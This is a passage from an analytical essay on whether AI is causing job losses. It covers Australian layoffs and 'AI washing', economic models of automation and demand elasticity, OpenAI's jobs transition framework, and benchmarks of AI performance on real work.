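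Commonwealth Bank offered its customer support staff their jobs back weeks after Altman said customer support was "totally, totally gone". The bank later invited him to Sydney.

One of them, Kathryn Sullivan, confronted the bank's leaders at its annual meeting in October 2025. She had worked there for 25 years, most recently writing scripts for a messaging chatbot and testing its answers. Chairman Paul O'Malley told her, "We made a mistake," according to Rose's *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*. Sullivan said not everyone had been offered the same job back. She decided not to return, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI then it backtracked*.

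The chatbot she worked on answered written messages, but the bank had justified the 45 redundancies by citing the voice bot on its phone line. Her story is still often told as that of a woman who trained her own replacement, and she has described it that way herself. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she says she had expected the chatbot to take over menial work and never thought it could handle a whole conversation.

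Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said the bank had been "caught out trying to dress up job cuts as innovation". She may be right, but managers may instead have believed the bot would do more than it did. The bank had installed it, and the 45 jobs were less than 2 per cent of the roughly 2,400 in its contact centres. Either way, the bank declared the jobs unnecessary before it had good evidence that staff were no longer needed to do the work.

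### What the bank cut in 2026

Commonwealth Bank cut more jobs in 2026, but it did not publicly blame AI for them. The main rounds were these:

| Announced | Jobs | Where | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | About 300 | Mostly technology | The bank did not directly link them to AI |
| April | 119 | Includes mobile lending managers; 43 at its subsidiary Bankwest | The union linked about six to automation |
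| July | 176 | Technology and engineering | The union alleged a move to India, which the bank denied |
| September | 172 | Technology, in New South Wales | "Structural and operational" changes, in the bank's words |

The Finance Sector Union made the February cuts public in *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*. Commonwealth Bank's own announcement that day, *Future workforce* (2026), was about a A$90 million training programme and did not mention the cuts. Two weeks earlier, Comyn had said he did not think AI would have "as significant an impact on the labour force as perhaps some have predicted", according to Capital Brief's *How CBA set the tone as corporate Australia faces AI jobs crossroads*.

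The April round shows how easily job cuts are attributed to AI. *CBA to axe over 100 more jobs in AI push* (Preston, 2026) presented all 119 losses as part of a broader effort to use AI. Yet even the union, which had good reason to stress the danger, linked only half a dozen to automation, according to Retail Banker International. The bank said some programmes were finishing and some work was becoming simpler. It also said its total staff had grown by about 2,500 in the last financial year.

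By September the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut that year, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The four rounds in the table add up to 767. The union may have included another 232 people whom the bank planned to redeploy in September, which would bring the total to 999. The bank replied that more than 500 people whose roles it had cut in 2026 had moved to other jobs in the company. If both figures are right, up to half of the people in the union's total still worked there.

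Most of the job losses were in technology, where AI tools have improved fastest, so AI could be responsible for some of them, but so could offshoring. In 2025 it emerged that Commonwealth Bank was hiring more than 100 engineers in India months after dismissing hundreds of Australian staff, and by that October it had more than 6,800 employees there. An outsider can't separate the two causes without knowing whether AI or staff in India now do the work.

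In a union survey of the bank's staff that Preston quotes, 72 per cent were worried about job security, mainly because of offshoring and AI. Later on the day of the Altman interview, Comyn told the conference that he had seen more uncertainty and anxiety across the workforce and that people had "very understandable concerns around this technology", Morrissey reports. In his article that morning, he had promised staff "early visibility into how work is changing". That promise is less convincing because the bank did not announce its February cuts itself.

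### WiseTech and the threats

The day after Commonwealth Bank's February cuts became public, the Sydney logistics software company WiseTech said it would cut 2,000 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce according to Capital Brief. WiseTech attributed the decision to rapid advances in products from Anthropic and OpenAI, Altman's company.

The cuts were still causing trouble three months later, when Altman addressed the Sydney conference. That week WiseTech told police about threats of violence against its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, and increased security at its headquarters, according to a Ground News summary that appears under the Reuters headline about Altman. The summary may be unreliable, because it puts WiseTech's cuts at a third of the workforce and attributes to Altman remarks that Comyn made in his article.

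The threats give other employers a strong reason not to mention AI when they cut jobs. They also help explain why an audience of Australian executives might have been glad to hear Altman say that AI would not cause a jobs apocalypse.

### NAB, Qantas, Canva and Atlassian

Australia had a second run of announcements in October and November 2026. National Australia Bank (NAB), a rival of Commonwealth Bank, said on 20 October that it would cut up to 2,500 jobs, about 6 per cent of its workforce. It blamed the economy, competition, customers' expectations and "rapid technological change", according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). The union said executives had refused to tell it whether AI was a cause. Chief executive Andrew Irvine has since said AI did not drive the plan (EconoTimes, *NAB, Qantas, Canva and Atlassian Announce Workforce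 Changes*, 2026).

Eleven days before the announcement, NAB's head of technology and AI, Pete Steel, told a parliamentary inquiry that the bank had not lost employees to AI and had moved people into customer-facing work instead. He added that this "will only go so far".

On 10 November the airline Qantas announced that a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture would affect around 850 corporate roles. Qantas plans to move much of the work to Accenture staff in India and introduce AI and automation in a later phase. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why the work first has to go to another group of employees if AI is making these jobs redundant (Jose and Chen, 2026, *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*).

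The first Australians to lose their roles would lose them to other workers. AI might still be part of the reason for the deal, because Qantas could argue that a contractor may be better at automating the work once it has gathered that work in one place.

The design software company Canva said a reorganisation after a period of slower growth would affect 1,271 people, or 22 per cent of its workforce. The number includes people who will change roles or relocate, and Canva has not said how many will leave. Atlassian, which makes project management software, had announced its cut of about 1,600 jobs in March, before the Sydney talk. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said AI was changing what staff the company needed. Atlassian also said the savings would help fund investment in AI and corporate sales.

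The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed these four companies in mid-November and concluded that the jobs apocalypse had not arrived. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, Quiggin (2026) points out that NAB has announced mass sackings in most years since 2010, long before ChatGPT, yet its total employment has not changed. He considers the Qantas plan simple offshoring, with AI added "to muddy the waters".

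He is right that NAB's history is enough of an explanation without AI, though the kinds of jobs could have changed even if the total stayed stable. He is less consistent about company statements, because he sees no reason to disbelieve NAB when it denies that AI was involved but dismisses Qantas when it says the opposite. The evidence about where the work is going supports him on Qantas, but on NAB he relies partly on the word of an employer that would prefer to avoid a fight about AI.

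Quiggin is less dismissive of the threat AI poses to Canva, because someone who wants a poster can now get one from an AI model in seconds and may decide not to pay for a subscription. He thinks Atlassian's products are harder to copy. Melbourne Institute's *Atlassian hits the AI wall* is more pessimistic about the company, arguing that AI lets it make software with fewer staff but also lets its customers build their own. Atlassian's share price had fallen about 80 per cent from its peak.

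If customers leave Canva, its designers will have lost their jobs because of AI, even though AI did none of Canva's work. Neither "AI replaced them" nor "AI was an excuse" describes that well.

All four employers also had ordinary reasons to cut costs. The Reserve Bank of Australia had raised interest rates five times in 2026, and unemployment had reached a five-year high of 4.7 per cent. The Reserve Bank said that month that AI had not caused widespread job losses, though it saw "tentative signs of adjustment" in weaker job adverts for occupations exposed to AI.

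### Counting employers' explanations

The most quoted total of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employers give. It does not investigate whether software now does the work.

By that method, AI accounted for more than 180,000 job cuts between May 2023 and July 2026, including 112,000 in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026). AI was the most common reason for cuts in every month from March to July 2026, including May, when Altman made his claim.

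The 2026 figure averages 16,000 a month, the same as Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's monthly effect on US payrolls. This is a coincidence, because Goldman estimated a net effect, while Challenger counts announced cuts without subtracting people who find other work or cuts that companies later abandon.

A few large employers can also change the total noticeably. The software company Oracle cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 and attributed the cuts to AI. If Challenger counted all of them, they would make up almost a fifth of the year's total.

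The rapid rise since 2025 could mean that AI is replacing more people, or that more executives now find it useful to say so. Challenger's numbers can't show which, because they are based only on the reasons employers give.

### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

The main incentive for AI washing, according to Gal, is that a company may face criticism for cutting jobs to save money but "can appear innovative and forward-looking" if it presents the same decision as an AI transformation. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, suggested that some companies use AI to cover for disappointing profits and a failure to deal with cautious consumers and geopolitical tension.

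Altman himself said at a summit in India in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" by companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he didn't know "what the exact percentage is". He said there was also "some real displacement", and that he expected the effect of AI doing jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*).

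The second part received less attention. It is gloomier than what he told Comyn three months later, though the two are consistent if the effect he had in mind falls short of an apocalypse. In June he told CNBC that the companies talking about AI layoffs were generally the ones using AI least. By then he had moved much closer to treating AI washing as the whole explanation.

Rogelberg also cites a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in which nearly 90 per cent of executives in four countries, including Australia, said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. That is hard to reconcile with AI being the leading reason for American job cuts. The discrepancy may arise partly because a few large companies account for most of the layoffs, while the survey covers thousands of firms. Executives may also describe their companies differently to researchers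 than to shareholders.

Companies also have reasons not to attribute job cuts to AI. An employer that does so may have to prove to a union or a tribunal that the software works, as Commonwealth Bank found, and may frighten the staff it wants to keep. The Australian telecommunications company Telstra denied that AI had caused its July 2025 cuts, yet its chief executive has told investors that AI will materially reduce the workforce by 2030, according to The New Daily (2026). Both statements could be accurate, but they also matched what employees and investors would each have preferred to hear.

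Companies' stated reasons for job cuts therefore cannot give even a reliable minimum or maximum for the number of jobs lost to AI. Challenger's total includes cuts that have little to do with AI, and it excludes jobs replaced by AI at companies that call the change simplification. It also excludes junior jobs that employers quietly leave unfilled.

### Cutting wages to pay for AI

Some layoffs are connected with AI even though AI has not taken over the work. Training and running large models requires expensive chips and data centres, and a company can cut staff to help pay for them.

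In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut almost 8,000 jobs, about a tenth of its staff. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) quotes Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, as saying this would help "offset the other investments we're making". Axios reported that Meta expected to spend at least $125 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that "AI costs a lot of money" and that layoffs can offset the cost. She added that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cuts.

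The job cuts save little compared with what Meta is spending on data centres. If each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $400,000 a year in pay and benefits, an invented but generous figure, dismissing them would save $3.2 billion a year, less than 3 per cent of $125 billion. The cuts may still reassure shareholders that the company is being careful.

Atlassian gave the same reason for part of its savings, and Oracle's cuts followed increased investment in AI. An Oracle employee who lost her job told the Irish Times that staff had been under pressure to use AI and were training something that would "ultimately replace us". She may be right, since a company can cut staff to pay for AI and then use it to avoid rehiring them.

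The distinction matters for a forecast because jobs that a company cuts to free up cash could return if it slows its spending or the investment pays off, whereas jobs that software does well probably won't. Several companies were already questioning the cost of AI by May. Axios reported that Uber's chief operating officer found AI spending "harder to justify", weeks after the company's technology chief had used up his 2026 budget on AI.

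### What would count as replacement

Better evidence would measure the work that AI is said to have taken over. An employer that says AI has replaced 45 telephone staff should be able to show how many calls the software now completes without a person, how many still reach one, and how both numbers have changed since before it introduced the software. Commonwealth Bank had a figure for the fall in calls, but its staff disputed it, and the fall was too small to explain the job cuts.

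The work must also no longer be done by anyone, including contractors, staff in another country or colleagues working overtime. Australia's legal test for redundancy is useful here because it depends on whether the employer still needs anyone to do the job. A fall in Qantas's payroll would not be evidence of automation if Accenture's payroll rose by a similar amount.

The posts then have to stay empty, with a year as a reasonable minimum, ideally including a busy period, when an overloaded bot would be most likely to fail. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced customer service staff with chatbots and later rehired some of them, and IBM brought people back after automating much of its personnel department, according to Information Age.

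The last requirement is a comparison between customers who have the bot and customers who don't, because calls might have fallen for another reason, such as the bank closing accounts or fixing a faulty app. If the bank introduced the bot for half of its customers first and calls to staff fell only in that half, the bot would be a much more convincing cause. Large companies often run such trials on their websites, so it would be reasonable to ask them for one.

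Standard Chartered could provide evidence of this kind before 2030. It has named the functions it intends to shrink and said AI will make the reduction possible. If it also published how much work those functions handle, how many contractors they use and how many people retrained, outsiders could calculate how many of the 7,800 jobs AI had replaced.

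## What economic theory says about when automation destroys jobs

Economists have fairly definite models of when automation cuts employment and when it raises it, and Altman's forecast depends on conditions he has seldom discussed. Suppose Commonwealth Bank's voice bot had worked and had handled nine in ten calls. The bank might then have needed only a tenth of its phone staff. It would have needed more than a tenth if people who used to give up in the queue had started calling, or if the staff also did other work.

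### Tasks and jobs

Most of these models treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), *Automation and New Tasks*, automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. New tasks that people do better raise it again. Altman's claim that people always find new jobs is an informal version of this second effect. But new tasks do not necessarily appear as fast as automation removes old ones. When Acemoglu and Restrepo examined US industries, they attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

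Whether automation destroys a job also depends on how many tasks the job has, as the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If a machine takes over one of a job's 20 tasks, the employer still needs someone for the other 19, but if it takes over a job's only task, the employer needs nobody. Employers also gain more from automating the last task than the first, because they can then stop paying the wage. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, even though consultants are much more exposed to today's AI.

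### A job that is nine-tenths automated

In a hypothetical industry, 100 people each review ten contracts a week at $200 per contract, and all of that money goes on wages. AI then takes over 90 per cent of the hours in the job. Each person can now review 100 contracts a week, so the price can fall to $20 without any cut in pay.

The number of workers the industry now needs depends on demand elasticity, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price. If the elasticity is *e* at every price, cutting the price to one-tenth multiplies sales by 10^*e*. Each worker produces ten times as much, so employment is multiplied by 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e* − 1).

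| Demand elasticity | Contracts a week | Customers' weekly spending | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $200,000 | 100 |
| 0 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | about 3,160 | about $63,000 | 32 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $200,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 31,600 | about $632,000 | 316 |

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, about 68 per cent of the jobs disappear. At 1, the number of jobs stays the same, and at 1.5 it roughly triples. Employment rises and falls with customers' total spending because wages are the only cost in this example. The same AI can therefore eliminate most jobs in one occupation and add jobs in another.

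Productivity gains today are typically much smaller than tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them at 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. With a gain of 25 per cent, employment would fall by 11 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 12 per cent at 1.5. Changes of that size could easily disappear in national totals, because they would affect only some occupations and would partly offset each other.

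### Why an elasticity above one may not be enough

The example overstates job growth because it assumes that labour is the only cost. Suppose instead that wages make up half of the $200 price, and rent, insurance and software make up the rest. AI cuts the labour cost from $100 to $10, but the price falls only to $110. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to about two and a half times their old level, while each person still produces ten times as much. The industry then needs about 25 people instead of 316. To keep all 100, it would need an elasticity of almost 4.

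The result is the same if labour is the only cost but firms keep half of the savings as profit, because the price again falls to $110. The result therefore depends heavily on competition and on what AI companies charge, since customers have to cover their fees too.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) also suggests that an elasticity above 1 doesn't necessarily protect jobs. In its simulation, where AI workers compete with people for jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8. At 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for about three-fifths of the lost jobs and layoffs for the rest. American payroll records show a similar pattern, though a simulation can't establish that AI caused it there.

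### The Jevons paradox

The case for optimism usually begins with William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist. He observed that as steam engines burned coal more efficiently, total coal consumption rose, because cheaper power had so many new uses. Altman's 2023 argument about the demand for software follows the same reasoning.

The Jevons paradox occurs only when demand is elastic enough. For it to apply to workers, human skill must also be hard to replace with technology, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). An efficient steam engine still needs coal, but a law firm with good enough software may be able to sell more advice without more lawyers.

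The best historical evidence supports the optimists only until demand is largely met. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) uses two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Manufacturing employment grew alongside productivity for a century or more because demand was highly elastic. Eventually people had most of the cloth and steel they wanted, and further productivity gains reduced employment.

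AI could take an industry through both stages quickly. Suppose demand for contract reviews has an elasticity of 1.5 until the price has halved, and 0.5 after that. If labour is again the only cost, employment rises from 100 to 141 as productivity doubles, then falls to 63 by the time productivity reaches ten times its original level. Someone who looked only at the first stage would conclude that AI creates jobs for contract reviewers.

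Low elasticity in one industry need not reduce total employment. In the table's 0.5 row, customers save about $137,000 a week on contracts, which they can spend elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the example of farm machinery, which replaced most of the jobs in the economy while labour continued to thrive. This is the best theoretical support for Altman's long-held view that whole occupations can vanish without mass unemployment, but it holds only if other industries need workers and the contract reviewers are able to work there.

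*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes one way this process could go wrong. A firm that replaces its staff keeps the savings, but other firms bear most of the loss when the laid-off workers spend less. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate more than is best for firms as a group. In the model, more productive AI makes this problem worse. It also makes goods cheaper, so people are not necessarily poorer overall.

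Some direct evidence supports the optimistic mechanism. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that AI strongly replaced labour in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment, because the firms that adopted it became more productive and needed more workers. This gives some support to Altman's claim about adopters hiring, although the Danish and French studies of generative AI found no such difference between adopters and other firms.

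### The bottleneck argument

The other common argument for optimism uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole process can become when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). That limit is ten when AI does 90 per cent of the work, which explains the tenfold gain in the example, and a hundred when it does 99 per cent.

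Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited both Jevons and Amdahl in May 2026. Under Amdahl's law, somebody must still do the remaining work, but it may not take many people. If AI did 99 per cent of contract review and the elasticity was 0.5, ten of the original 100 people would be enough.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make a stronger version of the argument in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that the value of a job's output comes from multiplying the quality of each task, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

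For example, an analyst has eight hours for four tasks. Each task's quality equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. With two hours on each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software takes over one task, the analyst can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, whose qualities multiply to about 19. Output is then about 19 times the quality of the software's work, so it exceeds 16 even if that quality is only 0.85, less than half the analyst's 2.

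Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up exposed tasks will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, and that pay can rise when a job is partly automated. The assumption in the example is generous, because a lawyer who spends ten times as long on strategy will probably not produce a strategy ten times as good. Someone also has to buy the extra output per person, so the number of jobs depends on demand here too.

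Their model also suggests that automation may come in jumps, because automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next. A firm may wait until it can adopt several tools together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that steady improvements in AI can produce uneven productivity gains when AI can perform steps in an unbroken sequence. Imas's point about the last task adds that an employee could become more valuable with every task the software takes over, until it takes over the last one. Together, these results make a period with few job losses weak evidence about the future.

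### Which tasks go

Two occupations can lose the same share of their tasks to automation and end up very differently. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, both of whom did a lot of routine work that computers took over. The accounting clerks lost mostly their simpler tasks and kept the problem-solving, while the inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as checking records and computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

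| | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The accounting job became harder to qualify for, so employment fell and pay rose, while the inventory job became easier to enter, so employment rose and pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, and they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

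Inventory clerks would look like the winners if we considered only employment. Altman's claim that AI will not cause a jobs apocalypse also concerns only the number of jobs, so it would still be true if AI created millions of jobs that paid less than the old ones.

### When machines can do the last tasks too

All of the optimistic results depend on there always being some work that AI cannot do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh study what happens as that work runs out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines first take over the tasks that need the least.

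Automation then has opposing effects on pay. It makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds people into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do, which lowers them. At first the productivity gain is larger, and later the crowding is. Investment can postpone the decline, because workers stay scarce as long as the stock of machines and other capital grows fast enough. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

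| What happens to human tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remainder each year, without end | They keep rising |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

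The fourth case is the hardest to reconcile with the bottleneck argument, because wages collapse even though some tasks always need a person. The later recovery would do little to help someone who was 55 when the collapse began.

Nobody in this model is unemployed, because people accept whatever wage the market offers. In a real economy, with minimum wages and people unwilling to work for very low pay, some of the damage would be lost jobs.

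*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less bleak about pay. Restrepo also expects machines to take over all the work that economic growth depends on, but he calculates that average wages would end up higher than before AGI. But wages could not rise above the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, so labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, thinks people might keep some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps including hospitality and customer support.

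The last stage of automation could also take a long time. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), AI improves by learning from data, and even when it eventually automates every task, it automates the final ones slowly.

### When change outruns retraining

Jevons's mechanism takes time because customers have to discover new uses for a cheaper service, firms have to expand, and people have to learn different work. In the earlier example, an industry loses 68 of its 100 jobs. If that takes 20 years, employment falls by less than 6 per cent a year. If a tenth of the staff leave each year anyway, employers need not dismiss anyone and can still hire a few beginners. If the same loss takes three years, employment falls by about 32 per cent a year, and even with those departures employers would have to dismiss more than a fifth of their staff annually.

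Workers find it harder to change jobs when AI affects similar occupations at the same time. Fan (2025) mapped 306 US occupations by the skills they require and found that AI's effects cluster in those that need similar skills. A bookkeeper's easiest move might be to payroll or claims processing, but employers there may be cutting back too. Fan estimates that 20 to 50 per cent of a change in demand for labour passes through to wages because people cannot easily move. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, also argue that a mismatch between workers' skills and new technology slows adjustment, and warn that firms may automate too fast.

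Economists often cite bank tellers and cash machines to show that automation can expand demand. Lichtenberg uses the same example as a warning, because the machines did not eliminate tellers at first, but the number of tellers fell sharply over two decades. Both lessons are reasonable. If AI caused the same fall within five years instead of two decades, many more tellers would have to find other work mid-career.

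### When AI takes over the tasks on which juniors learn

A larger legal market could employ more lawyers and still have no jobs for beginners. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that removing an occupation's simpler tasks "winnows out less expert workers". Those tasks make up most of a junior lawyer's job, and doing them is how juniors learn to do the rest.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that how firms combine tasks can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated work. Suppose a law firm has ten senior lawyers and 20 juniors who review documents. AI takes over the reviewing, the firm's prices fall, and demand rises enough to employ 15 senior lawyers. The Jevons paradox holds for the senior lawyers, but the firm has gone from 30 lawyers to 15 and no longer trains anyone.

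A firm that sees the shortage coming may still not fix it. Training a junior is expensive, and a rival can hire them afterwards, so each firm would prefer the others to do the training. High demand for experienced staff does not solve this problem and might make poaching more attractive.

This argument fits the employment evidence better than the other theoretical arguments do, particularly Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting AI saw junior employment, but not senior employment, fall relative to other firms.

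### OpenAI's jobs framework

OpenAI's economists had worked through many of these ideas before Altman spoke in Sydney. In April 2026 the company published Richmond (2026), *The AI jobs transition framework*, with an introduction by its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Richmond starts from the premise that exposure alone is too imprecise a measure to predict which jobs AI will disrupt first.

OpenAI's online summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), reduces the method to three questions: whether AI can do much of an occupation's work, whether the work still needs a person to do it, oversee it or answer for it, and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to offset the labour saved. Richmond applied these questions to 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs.

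If AI cannot do much of the work, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change. If AI can do much of the work and demand is likely to grow enough, the occupation could expand. The remaining occupations are likely to reorganise if they still need a person, and face a higher risk of automation if they don't.

| Group | Share of jobs | OpenAI's examples | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
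|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, counsellors, financial advisers | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Richmond says the shares are not forecasts of job losses. An occupation in the riskiest group might lose a few of its jobs or nearly all of them, and the framework does not estimate how many.

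Its weakest component is demand elasticity, which largely determines the result in the example above. Richmond had no measured elasticities for most occupations, so he asked a version of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own model, how much more of each occupation's output people would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10 per cent. He acknowledges that the answers are rough proxies but calls them largely consistent with published research. In one of his comparisons, however, the model's estimates for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45, ignoring the minus sign, while the study he cites found 0.72. Even an accurate estimate for a 10 per cent price cut would be a poor guide to the effect of a 90 per cent cut. Richmond accepts that AI could eventually make some output so abundant that demand cannot keep up.

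Sorting occupations by how AI will affect employment is uncertain, as the example of software developers shows. Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, reported that software engineering could grow with AI. OpenAI's web summary, published eight days later, uses developers as an example of the jobs likely to reorganise, a group in which employment may fall.

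The unemployment figures do not yet support the framework either, because unemployment rose most in the group that Richmond expected AI to affect least. OpenAI notes that AI's effects may appear first in hiring, pay or entry-level openings. The unemployment rates would miss people looking for a first job, because Richmond sorted unemployed people by their last occupation.

### What the framework implies about the Sydney forecast

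The framework is compatible with the forecast Altman made in Sydney a month later, but it gives much less reason for optimism. The groups in which AI might reduce employment contain 42 per cent of US jobs, or about 62 million, while the group that could grow contains 12 per cent. Unlike Altman in Sydney, Richmond limits his analysis to the near term, and he says concerns about broad displacement remain important.

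Altman and Richmond also differ on why people keep their jobs. Altman emphasised the "human part" of work, but Richmond excluded any general preference for dealing with people from his main measure. He counted a person as necessary where the law requires one, where the work is physical, or where its value depends on a relationship, as in teaching. He did not count customer service, though he noted that many people still prefer to talk to a human.

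Altman's explanation could matter more in the long run than in Richmond's near-term map. Korinek and Suh found that if society reserves enough jobs for people, wages can keep growing even when machines can do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist or doctor if a far more capable machine were available. On CNBC, Altman added jaggedness to his explanation. This is a bottleneck argument, and jaggedness protects jobs only while AI remains bad at the remaining tasks.

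OpenAI's summary raises the question of whether junior roles in reorganised occupations will still give people a chance to learn, which does not appear in the published accounts of the Sydney interview. Altman was relieved that more entry-level jobs had not disappeared. Nothing in the framework suggests that these jobs are safe, and OpenAI expects reorganisation in occupations including law, accounting and financial analysis, where many graduates look for their first office job.

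## What tests of AI on real work show about uneven ability

Altman said on CNBC that he had become more positive about jobs partly because AI ability was jagged, or uneven. He said models were superb at some things but no good at "long-term, complex task supervision". People who used them well could therefore produce far more than the models could alone, and he thought this would continue "for much longer".

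He was right about the models of May 2026. Six months later, models could finish much longer and more complete pieces of work, but they still did badly on tasks that need judgement and have no agreed answer. How far this weakness protects jobs depends on how long it lasts and how many people are needed to make up for it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example of uneven ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who judged these tasks by the hours they take would consider them about equally demanding, and would mostly have to try GPT-5 on them to find out which ones it can do reliably.

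### GDPval and the "small tasks" correction

OpenAI's test, GDPval, compares AI with people on single pieces of office work. It covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI picked the sectors that contribute most to US GDP and, within each, the five highest-earning occupations that people do mostly on a computer. An expert in the occupation sees the task and ranks two unlabelled results, such as spreadsheets or presentations, one from the model and one from a human expert.

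In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human expert in nearly half of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. In updated results, the best model scored roughly 74 per cent, a figure that includes ties. A model that won 40 comparisons out of 100, tied 34 and lost 26 would score 74 per cent while beating the experts less than half the time.

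OpenAI made the claim that Altman later wished it had limited to "small tasks" when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. His wording is closer to what GDPval measures, because the test has only 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, 1,320 in total, and models get a single attempt at each task. The tasks don't require a model to chase a missing file, notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing, or decide what to do next. A model could score very well and still be useless at the supervision Altman was talking about.

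But OpenAI designed the test and knew its limits in 2025. Altman's correction changed how he described an old result and added no new evidence about what models could do.

A newer ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, also uses GDPval tasks. It gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. These are Elo scores, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. A gap of ten points means the stronger model would win about 51 comparisons in 100, so the leaders are nearly tied. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how any of them would compare with a human professional such as an accountant.

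### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a real job because an AI agent has to complete an entire commission. Its 240 freelance projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took people more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. For one project, the client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover.

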